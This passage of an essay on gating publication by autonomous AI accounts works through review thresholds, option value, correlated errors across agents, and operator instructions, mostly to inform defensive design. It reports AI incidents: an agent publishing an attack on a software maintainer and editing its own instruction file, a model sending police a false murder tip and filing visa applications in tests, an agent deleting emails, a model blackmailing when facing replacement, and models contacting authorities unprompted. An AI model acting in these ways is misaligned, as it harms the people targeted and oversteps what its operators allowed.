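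Hobbyists may escape even this requirement. Article 50(4) binds deployers, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A "social experiment" like MJ Rathbun might well be exempt.

### What platforms ask of automated accounts

Platforms can ask for an operator's details before an account posts anything. As of 2025, GitHub's terms allowed "machine accounts" for automated work, but a human had to set one up, supply a valid email address and take responsibility for what it did. X told operators of automated accounts to state what the account was and who was responsible for it, and offered a label linking a bot to its operator's account. English Wikipedia generally required operators to get approval before their bots edited.

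GitHub's rule gives a court a starting point, but it doesn't let the target of a post find out whom to contact. X's rule lets anyone find out, if operators follow it. Wikipedia reviews what a bot will do before approving it, which works well for a program that fixes broken links but less well for an agent that might write anything.

Matplotlib requires new code to have a human contact who, according to HIIG, can take responsibility for the changes. The rule applies only to code, so it did not stop MJ Rathbun from commenting in the project's thread.

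### The case against ungated publishing

An AI account may have nobody who answers for it, because its operator can't be found or ignores what it does. The argument that such an account should not publish without a gate has four premises.

1. Some posts do harm that nobody can undo by deleting them.
2. With human authors, responsibility limits this harm. People check what they publish because they may have to answer for it, and afterwards they can be made to correct it or pay.
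3. When nobody answers for an account, no person has this reason to check its posts, and nobody can be made to put things right.
4. A gate can supply the missing check before publication.

The first premise is secure. The second is generally true, although many people post recklessly under their own names. The third leaves out the model, whose training may keep it from writing an attack even when nobody fears a lawsuit.

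The fourth premise depends on who runs the gate. If an anonymous operator says he reviews every post, outsiders can't tell whether he does. The argument therefore works best as advice to platforms, which could require either a known operator or a check that they control. The worst posts would still need a gate even if the operator were known, because money and apologies can't undo the disclosure of someone's address to strangers. Since the first premise covers only some posts, the argument doesn't justify holding posts such as hourly river levels for review.

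An AI agent's post that nobody has read differs from anonymous human speech because no person has decided that it is worth publishing. One objection is that we accept anonymous speech from people, which whistleblowers and dissidents depend on, and nobody proposes that a stranger should approve their posts first. But an anonymous writer knows what she is accusing someone of and has decided that it is worth saying, even if readers can't tell who she is.

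The objection is stronger against rules that force operators to reveal their names. A dissident who publishes through an agent could be in danger if her name appeared on the agent's profile, but she could read each post before it went out without revealing her identity. A platform could also hold her details privately and release them only under a court order, though that wouldn't protect her from a hostile government's courts.

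A second objection is that a label is enough, because readers who know that an AI wrote a post can discount it. Walters's case gives this some support, because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe ChatGPT's output. But the Hamburg court reasoned that users would give Grok's posts special weight, because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts. HIIG also argues that text without a visible author can seem more objective, though it reports no experiment of its own.

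Both views may be right about their own cases. The journalist had the original complaint and could check the summary against it, while someone scrolling through X usually has nothing to compare a post with. Many commenters took MJ Rathbun's side even though its website identified it as an AI agent. A label may be enough for an AI's film reviews, but it is a poor safeguard against accusations. It also can't protect a secret or stop a machine from installing a harmful package.

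### Whether review changes the voice

Some people want an AI to publish in its own name because they are interested in what it would write if left alone, and a gate may seem to defeat that purpose. Anthropic faced this issue with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. The company interviews models about their preferences before retiring them, and Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside of answering people's questions. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The resulting newsletter, Claude's Corner, was planned to run weekly essays for at least three months.

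According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff review each of Opus 3's essays and post it by hand. They don't edit the essays, and they promised "a high bar for vetoing any content", but didn't say what would justify a veto. Opus 3 does not speak for Anthropic, which doesn't necessarily endorse its views.

A person sends each post on Claude's Corner, so it is not an autonomous AI account, but it shows how an AI's byline can coexist with human review. Opus 3 writes and signs the text, Anthropic's staff decide whether to publish it, and a reader with a complaint knows which company to contact. The disclaimer identifies whose opinions the essays express, but it might not protect Anthropic in a court that reasoned as Hamburg's did, since the company presents the essays itself and its staff have read them.

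An editor who rewrites a paragraph puts words under the model's name that it didn't write, while a veto leaves each published essay as the model wrote it but changes which essays readers see. If staff reject one essay in fifty, readers see nearly everything. If staff request ten drafts a week and publish only their favorite, the newsletter reflects their taste as much as the model's. A high bar for vetoes keeps Claude's Corner closer to publishing everything, and readers could check this if staff published the number of vetoes and the reasons for them.

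A veto can also influence essays that nobody rejects. If the model is told that staff will read its drafts, it may avoid subjects they seem likely to dislike, as a human columnist might. This makes it harder to learn what the model would write unsupervised, although training has already shaped what it tends to write.

The prompts probably matter more than the veto. Anthropic planned to experiment with prompting Opus 3 very minimally, showing the model its past entries, and giving it access to news or company updates. Each choice affects what Opus 3 writes about before a reviewer sees the draft. MJ Rathbun published without review, but much of its voice came from its instruction file.

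## When the risk justifies stopping a post

Even a gate that works well takes up reviewers' time and sometimes stops a harmless post. An operator should ask for a review only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs these drawbacks, which happens above a certain probability of harm.

### The threshold for review

Let p be the probability that a post is harmful. A harmful post causes a lasting loss L = H(1 − r), where H is the harm it would do if nobody responded and r is the recoverable share. A harmless post brings a benefit B. Publishing without review then has an expected value of

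(1 − p)B − pL

Now suppose someone reviews the post first, at a cost c. The reviewer stops a harmful post with probability d (the catch rate) and a harmless one with probability f (the false-stop rate). A stopped post is worth nothing. The expected value becomes

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c

Review prevents a loss of pdL on average. It costs c, plus (1 − p)fB for the harmless posts that never appear. It therefore pays when

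p > (c + fB) / (dL + fB)

Suppose every quantity is measured in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of work. A review uses 2 units, a harmless post is worth 10, and a harmful one would do 1,000 units of harm. The reviewer catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If r is 0.9, then L is 100 and the threshold is 2.5/80.5, or about 3.1%. If r is 0, then L is 1,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.31%.

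Since r depends on how quickly the operator responds, an operator who watches the account all day might reasonably let a post with a 1% risk go out unreviewed, while one who checks once a week should have it reviewed first.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule for AI agents in general, which is to ask a human when the probability of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. The formula above reduces to this rule if the reviewer never makes mistakes. In the example where r is 0.9, a perfect reviewer would be worth using when the probability of error is above 2%, so the reviewer's mistakes raise the threshold by about half.

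It makes sense to check posts at a much lower risk than would justify having someone else write them. Someone who rewrites a post can introduce new errors, while a reviewer who only approves or rejects it can't make it worse. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. If the senior succeeds 80% of the time and the costs are the same as above, the junior should hand over its last step only if its own chance of failure exceeds 22%. A post that is 95% likely to be fine is well below that threshold, but a reviewer who misses a fifth of harmful posts can still be useful for checking it.

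The formula covers one post at a time, but an agent often builds on what it has already published. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. In its example, an action's expected harm is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, so review would never be worthwhile if errors didn't spread. Because they do, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the agent's actions. For the same reason, an account that cites its own old posts as evidence needs a lower threshold.

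### When to block without review

If a post is risky enough, even a reviewer's approval doesn't make it worth publishing. Blocking it outright has a value of zero, which is better than reviewing it when

p > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − d)L)

With the same numbers, there are three ranges:

| Best choice | r = 0.9 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish without review | p below 3.1% | p below 0.31% |
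| Review | 3.1% to 25% | 0.31% to 3.6% |
| Block | p above 25% | p above 3.6% |

Doctors use a similar pair of thresholds. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer worked out when an imperfect test is worth doing. A doctor rules out a disease without testing if it is unlikely enough, and treats it without testing if it is likely enough. The test is useful only between the two thresholds, where the result could change the decision.

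Review can also cost too much to be worthwhile at any level of risk. In the example with r at 0.9, this happens if a review costs more than about 6.8 units. The operator should then publish posts with a risk below B/(B + L), or 9.1%, and block the rest. An account that sends thousands of short replies a day may be in this position, since few of its replies are worth a person's time. Such an account does better to drop a doubtful reply than to queue it for a reviewer.

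### The value of waiting

A third possibility is to wait until more is known. Economists have studied this choice for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an act that can't be undone and has uncertain consequences. This is called the irreversibility effect.

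*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the model in two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild and decide later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land will be. A planner who will learn nothing more can only choose whatever is better on average. But if she will learn the land's value before the second period and hasn't yet developed it, she can choose whatever is actually better. The expected gain from keeping this choice open is the option value. It is never negative, because a planner who learns nothing useful can still choose what looked best on average.

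The same calculation works for a post. Suppose the probability of harm (p) is 5%, the benefit of a harmless post (B) is 10 units and the loss from a harmful one (L) is 100. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units. If waiting a day would show for certain whether the post is harmful, the agent could wait and publish only if it is harmless, which is worth 9.5 units before counting any loss from the delay. The option value is the difference, 5 units, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than that. If a harmful post has only a one-in-ten chance of being found out during the day, the option value falls to 0.5 units.

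Even with the irreversibility effect, acting now can be better than waiting. In Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example, developing a tract in Mexico would destroy a wild relative of maize that might help breeders. The option value is $0.328 billion, but the planner should still develop the tract if the extra first-period benefits exceed that amount.

The argument applies to a post only if r is low. When r is close to 1, the agent loses little by publishing and fixing problems afterwards.

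The agent must also be uncertain about something that waiting could resolve. An agent about to post someone's password already knows enough to stop. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that when no new information will turn up, delay helps only if the action itself is likely to become more beneficial with time. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather information as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

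This requirement is the hardest for a post to meet. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner can learn without developing the land, for example by researching its wild species. But an author often learns that a post is wrong from its readers, who can't respond until it is published. If MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh had sat unread in a folder overnight, the delay would probably have achieved nothing. It would have been more useful if the agent had asked the matplotlib maintainers about the code in the meantime, since their technical reasons for not wanting the speed-up weaken the agent's charge of hypocrisy.

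The original result also assumes either that benefits rise linearly with the amount of development or that the choice is all or nothing. Economists have disputed how far it extends to choices about how much to develop. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely for those choices too. This dispute matters little for posts, because an agent usually either publishes a post or doesn't.

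### When silence does the damage

Waiting keeps a choice open only if the post will still be useful later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can get the time back. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that spending on cleaner equipment is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait, but so is the damage from pollution in the meantime, which is a reason to act. Either reason can outweigh the other, depending on the numbers.

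Delaying a post can do harm when the post is a true and urgent warning. If an agent finds a password-stealing package on a public software registry, even an hour's delay could do real damage, as the upload in Anthropic's test showed.

Review delays even approved warnings. If the delay reduces the benefit by D, fB in the review formula becomes fB + (1 − f)D. Suppose an immediate warning is worth 500 units, an hour's review would reduce that by 200, and a false warning would do 100 units of lasting harm to the package's author. With the same reviewer as before, the threshold is 217/295, or 74%, so the agent should publish immediately even if the warning has a 70% chance of being false. If a false warning would do 1,000 units of lasting harm, the threshold drops to 21%, which is still far above the 0.31% for an ordinary post.

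Doctors reason the same way about dangerous diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when they think it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly.

This is a good argument for letting some posts skip review, but the agent shouldn't decide which. An agent that is wrong about the facts will probably be wrong about the urgency too. If an agent could skip review by calling a post a warning, it could publish an accusation that way.

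Reporting a problem privately is often better than publishing or staying silent. The agent could email the registry's security staff, who can remove the package for everyone. This would bring much of the benefit of publishing, and if the agent is wrong, only a few people will have read the accusation. Publishing is more clearly justified if nobody answers, or if the people who could fix the problem are causing it.

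Most posts aren't urgent, so wrongly holding one back does much less harm. A film review is nearly as useful the next day, though an hourly river level is almost useless by then. Operators may still underestimate the total harm from wrongly held posts, because people complain about harmful posts but not about useful ones they never saw.

### Many accounts with the same information

So far the calculation has involved a single account. But many agents can come across the same rumour or leaked document, and if any one of them publishes it, it is public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes publication too likely even if everyone means well. If N people each have a probability p of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

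1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 accounts each have an independent 5% chance of publishing wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This can happen even if the accounts are unbiased, because the decision falls to whichever one most overestimates the value of publishing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of news outlets deciding whether to name a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged.

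One remedy is for each account to require a bigger expected benefit before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much bigger when the true values vary as widely as the errors in judging them. If there are two agents, each should act only if the benefit seems at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if there are four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. They also suggest a majority vote or, where the agents can't communicate, that an agent act only if most of them would probably have voted in favour.

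This extra caution is warranted because other people's silence can be evidence that a post would be harmful. Suppose two accounts receive the same tip, which has a 10% chance of being harmful to publish. Each account publishes 90% of harmless tips and 5% of harmful ones. If one account learns that the other considered the tip and didn't publish it, it should raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to 51%. If the other account hasn't seen the tip, its silence isn't evidence of harm.

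It also means little if both accounts run copies of one model and received the same text, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where 20 copies always make the same choice, the chance that at least one publishes wrongly is 5%, not 64%, but if one does, all 20 do.

Suppose 20 accounts each have a 5% chance of making a wrong post. The average is one wrong post whether the accounts are independent or identical copies that all make the same mistake together. If the risk is leaking a secret, identical copies are safer, because they are less likely to leak it at all and the first post does most of the damage. With a false accusation, each post adds readers, and identical copies would make the accusation 20 times. Readers may also take the agreement as confirmation.

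Real copies share some errors but not all, because they have different instructions and memories. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance of a shared error that makes all 20 accounts publish a wrong post, and separate errors bring each account's total risk to 5%. The chance of at least one wrong post is then about 42%.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same six of 46 hard science questions, and their shared wrong answers tended to be confident.

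*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models judge the same claims. In one set of tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. If these figures applied to two accounts that are each 5% likely to publish wrongly, both would publish wrongly 2.0% of the time if their models were from the same family and 1.5% if they were from different families, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. A vote among AI accounts is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

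Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them presumably opposed publication. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, goes further, arguing that people don't need another reason to hold back because loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already discourage them from acting alone. This is a strong objection for humans, but an AI agent has no career to lose, can't go to prison, and may have an anonymous operator. Its training may make it cautious, but an operator can't assume that it will be as reluctant as Ellsberg's colleagues.

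The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can veto an action. If posts must pass three independent gates that each stop 5% of harmless posts, the gates together will stop about 14% of harmless posts. Adding gates therefore blocks more harmless posts as well as more harmful ones.

### Where the estimates come from

The formula is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Operators can measure d and f by testing the gate on posts they have already judged, but p and H are harder to estimate.

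An account's record gives a rough value for p, but serious harm should be rare, and rare events take a long time to measure. If 0.3% of an account's posts were harmful, it would still have about a 5% chance of publishing 1,000 in a row without harm. So even a clean record of that length is barely enough to show that an account is below the 0.31% threshold. It is also weak evidence about unusual posts. Even if MJ Rathbun had made a hundred good bug fixes, nobody could have predicted from them how it would react to a rejection.

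A model can instead estimate the risk of each post. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models estimate their own accuracy on tasks such as predicting whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or ask a human. The models were overconfident in 66% of the cases compared. Even when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, they differed greatly in the accuracy they required before acting. GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time when it was about 53% likely to be right, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Stronger models have appeared since, but an operator who changes models should not assume that the new one will be equally cautious.

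For H, the operator needs to judge values as well as facts. The operator can ask people how many harmless posts they would give up to prevent one harmful post. If the answer is 100, L is about 100 times B. Researchers have tried this kind of weighing with doctors, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on how best to set a treatment threshold, decades after the idea was introduced.

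A single post can also do several kinds of harm, each with its own r. For example, a post might have a 2% chance of giving a wrong date, with a lasting loss of 1 unit, and a 0.5% chance of revealing someone's address, with a lasting loss of 1,000. The expected lasting loss is 0.02 units from the date and 5 from the address. An estimate of the overall chance that "something is wrong" would mostly reflect the chance of a wrong date, even though the address accounts for almost all of the expected loss.

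The choice of H can decide the result almost by itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) scored a gate on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The penalty for letting through an action that should have been blocked was 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. Sending almost everything to a human gave the lowest penalty, but Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed this.

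People may also disagree about which posts are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ less, but an operator should at least check whether two of them give the same post similar values of p.

### When the estimates are poor

If L is large, the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/L, so an operator who underestimates the harm by a factor of ten will set the threshold about ten times too high. But mistakenly skipping a review can lead to a much larger loss than doing an unnecessary one. In the example where r is 0, the difference is about 22-fold: skipping the review of a post with a 5% chance of harm leads to an expected loss of about 37.5 units, while reviewing a post with a 0.1% chance leads to a loss of about 1.7 units.

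It therefore makes sense to lean towards review when the possible harm is serious and hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends the same for AI that helps triage emergency patients. The AI should tend to rate patients as more urgent, because sending a critically ill person to the waiting room is far worse than seeing a healthy one too soon.

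An operator can send too many posts to review, because reviewers get tired. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions and then became less careful. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of actions let through only 42%. The result depends on a rate of tiring that Turan assumed and didn't measure in people, but it shows a weakness in the formula. A lower threshold sends more posts to the reviewer, which may reduce the catch rate, d. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the 3.1% threshold would rise to 6.2%, so the operator should set the threshold using the catch rate expected at the resulting workload.

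### When a fixed rule works better

An operator who can't estimate p for each post can still make a rule for each type of post. The table uses the same costs and reviewer as before, with invented values for p and L.

| Type of post | p | L | Review above | Block above | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly river level | 0.1% | 10 | 29% | 65% | Publish |
| Comment on a bug report | 2% | 50 | 6.2% | 38% | Publish |
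| Criticism of a named private person | 5% | 500 | 0.62% | 6.8% | Review |
| Someone's home address | 50% | 1,000 | 0.31% | 3.6% | Block |

These rules don't need precise numbers. They would still allow the river level if its risk were a hundred times higher, and still block the address if its risk were ten times lower. A fixed rule is best in such cases, because estimating the risk of each post separately would add errors and rarely improve the decision. An agent can also persuade itself that a particular address is harmless more easily than it can argue its way around a ban on posting addresses.

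Huang and Zhou describe a gate that combines such rules with human judgement. It first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. For an AI account, an estimate of p could help sort the remaining posts so that the reviewer sees only the riskier ones.

The categories need to suit the account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a human before any irreversible action, however confident the agent is. This rule works well for an agent that mostly edits private files and occasionally sends an email, but for an account that mainly publishes, it would send nearly every post to a reviewer, including the river level updates.

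Rules based on where a post appears are easy to enforce but can miss harmful posts. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was one of many blog posts on its own site, so a rule that allowed ordinary blog posts would have let it through. A rule about criticism of private individuals would have caught it only if software recognised that Shambaugh was a private individual and that the post criticised him. Such software makes mistakes, so even a fixed rule of this kind depends on an estimate.

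## What the agent is told and trained to hold back

An agent's own restraint is the first gate on its posts. It also uses the fewest resources, because it takes no reviewer's time and can stop a post before the agent writes it, but it relies on the model to prevent its own mistakes. The operator can give the agent written instructions about what to leave alone, the developer can train the model to pause before consequential acts, and the harness can make the model reread each draft before sending it.

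### Written instructions

The harness adds the operator's instructions to the text the model reads, alongside web pages, messages from strangers and the agent's own notes. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the other text, but a model can still fail to follow them. If the model requests a forbidden command, the harness will run it unless another gate blocks it.

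An instruction also has to be in the model's context when the model acts. The Meta employee whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails had told it to check with her first. By her account, the inbox was so big that the software condensed the session, and the summary left out her instruction. Another agent, MJ Rathbun, could rewrite its own instruction file. An operator can guard against both problems by keeping the publishing rules in a file the agent can't edit and having the harness reinsert them just before every public action.

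It is harder to think of everything worth forbidding. In July 2026, a Claude model appears to have stayed within a sensible list of prohibitions while sending the police false information about a murder.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. One of its four categories is submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have".

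The model in the police case was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model that Anthropic released in 2025. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. Anthropic had banned it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic said in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

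At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model was on a PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com page about a homicide. In the page's tip form, it wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street mentioned on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, adds that the page contained no description of the killer and that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

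The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials didn't explain why. Nothing on Anthropic's side had stopped it, and if the spam filter had let it through, a detective would have received an anonymous report of a sighting with no way to question the witness.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), most of the cases in Anthropic's report came from a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic later widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, which they say happened on 7 October and a note in Anthropic's report dates to 8 October. They called the delay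 "unacceptable".

Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The empty contact fields fit this explanation, since a model trying to deceive the police would have had reason to invent a witness. But the recipient of a form sees only the text, which in this case looked like a statement from a member of the public.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions. In testing, the new tooling blocked every case in the report, but this is a modest result because its developers built it with those cases in mind. Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often Claude does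 this.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) also mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before the last step. This may be the same incident that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported in December, when it said Anthropic's tests had produced 20 US visa applications, filed through the State Department's website. One dated from May and the other 19 from August. The department had processed none of them when they came to light. The dates show that an unnoticed mistake can recur many times before anyone finds it.

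### Why "nothing destructive" was the wrong rule

The tip didn't literally break any of the five prohibitions. The model didn't log in, create an account, enter personal data or buy anything, and the tip didn't delete or overwrite anything. The instruction is weak if it rules out the tip only by someone arguing that a false lead is destructive because it damages an investigation.

A rule against irreversible actions would have covered the tip much more clearly, because the form offered no way to withdraw it. Anthropic could tell the police that the tip was false, but only once it knew. If detectives had spent August looking for the witness, a correction in October would not have recovered that time. The table compares the two rules with a ban on submitting forms.

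| Instruction | Search a website | Send the police tip | Delete a file that has a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing destructive | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Do nothing irreversible | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Submit no forms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The rule "do nothing irreversible" best identifies which actions to hold back here, but it is the hardest to apply because the agent has to estimate an action's consequences before taking it. A ban on submitting forms needs no such estimate. It is too broad, because searches usually submit a form too, but the operator can exempt them.

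The broad ban would have had almost no downside for this task, because Anthropic wanted examples of tasks on web pages, and a model that fills in a form and stops before sending it provides nearly as good an example. When an action has almost no benefit, even a tiny risk justifies forbidding it. An operator whose agent has to contact people can't use such a ban, but can list the forms and addresses the agent may use and forbid the rest. Leaving something off a list of permitted actions usually means that the agent fails to do something useful, while leaving something off a list of prohibitions can result in a false police report. MJ Rathbun's file used the riskier kind of list, with two prohibitions.

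### Training a model to pause

No operator can foresee every situation, so developers also try to train caution into the model. They describe how they want it to behave, then put it in many invented situations, such as one where it is about to email a company's whole customer list. People or other models score its responses against the description, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The model then tends to be cautious even in situations nobody listed, though this isn't guaranteed.

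In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use "special caution about potentially destructive actions" when working autonomously, because pausing for a human is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Like the instructions in the police case, this passage is a poor fit for publishing, which usually destroys nothing. But the constitution also includes reversibility among the factors Claude should weigh when an action might do harm. In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to limit side effects, to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and to consult the user when unsure, or "err on the side of caution" if they can't.

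An autonomous AI account often has no one to consult, at least for some hours. Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to put its question to a human, make its choices reversible, and continue with other work in the meantime. An agent running a blog can do this by saving the post as a draft and messaging the operator. The harness then has to treat no reply as a refusal, because an agent that hears nothing overnight may otherwise decide it has waited long enough and publish.

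The best data on how often an agent stops to ask come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the same study of agent autonomy in which Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

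These figures show that a model can do much of the stopping itself, but most of the stops had little to do with risk. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% were requests for approval before taking an action. The users were also at their computers, where answering a question takes a few seconds. A count of questions doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked but didn't, which matters most to someone relying on it as a gate.

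Tests of risky behaviour come closer to measuring this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, reports that the model failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. But in another test, set in Claude Code, where the testers supplied the opening of the response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%.

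One likely reason for the gap is that a model tends to continue what it appears to have started, though the tests differ in other ways too. An agent often reaches the point of publishing after many steps in the same direction. MJ Rathbun had already researched Scott Shambaugh and written the whole attack when it published the post. Testing a model by asking it, with no earlier steps, whether it would publish an attack on a programmer would probably overstate its restraint.

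Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate of 0.01%, an agent that produced 1,000 responses a day would do this about once every ten days.

Good results on dramatic tests are also weak evidence that a model will avoid ordinary mistakes. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of runs when it faced replacement in a simulated company, and that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on these tests. Yet Haiku 4.5 is the model that sent the police tip. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative. Even a model that would never blackmail anyone can fill in the wrong form, because it may not notice that there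 is anything to refrain from.

### Rereading the draft

Self-review gives the model another chance to catch problems in a draft before it is published. When the agent tries to publish, the harness first returns the draft to the model with a set of questions, and the model must approve, revise or drop it. This costs a fraction of a cent for a short post and takes seconds.

Having a model reread its own post before publishing works best for slips. A model that pasted a log file into a blog post, for example, may notice that the log contains a password. Rereading works less well when the model believes what it wrote, and it can even do harm. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school maths problems without telling it which were wrong. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% because it changed more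 right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so these numbers are out of date. But a model rereading its own post still has no more information than when it wrote it, unless the harness supplies some.

MJ Rathbun listed its attack post as an accomplishment in the log it wrote soon after publishing, and it apologized only after people objected. This suggests that reviewing the same material again would not have stopped the post. Other people's reactions apparently did make a difference, but they weren't available before it published.

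How much self-review helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that out of 100 harmful drafts, 60 contain slips and 40 rest on bad judgement, and that self-review catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the bad judgements. It stops 52 drafts. Of the 48 that get through, 36 rest on bad judgement. A second review with the same catch rates for each kind would stop only about 13 of the remaining 48, or 28%. An operator who saw the first review stop about half of the harmful drafts and expected the same from the second would greatly overestimate it.

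The review is more likely to catch problems if the operator runs it in a new session, where the model sees the draft and its sources but not the conversation that led to it. Specific questions help more than "Is this post all right?" In Shambaugh's case, the operator could have set up the harness to prompt the model to identify which claims about a named person the sources supported. They supported the claim that matplotlib had merged his optimisations, but not that he felt threatened. A review by a different model is an automated check rather than self-review.

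### When a model decides to report someone

Restraint is most controversial when an agent finds what looks like a crime. Keeping quiet might allow people to be harmed, but reporting it means accusing someone based on a few documents.

The behaviour became widely known through Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its report on pre-release tests of the two models. Testers put Opus 4 in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test, where it worked for a fictional drug company that was falsifying clinical trial data, it wrote to the US drug regulator. Anthropic gave no rate beyond "frequently". It said earlier models had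 done this too, though less readily, and advised users to be careful with instructions that encourage boldness.

The programmer Theo Browne turned a similar drug-trial scenario into a test called SnitchBench, which counts how often a model contacts the government or the press. In July 2025, Browne reported that xAI's Grok 4 did so more than any other model tested, contacting the government in every run of at least one version of the test.

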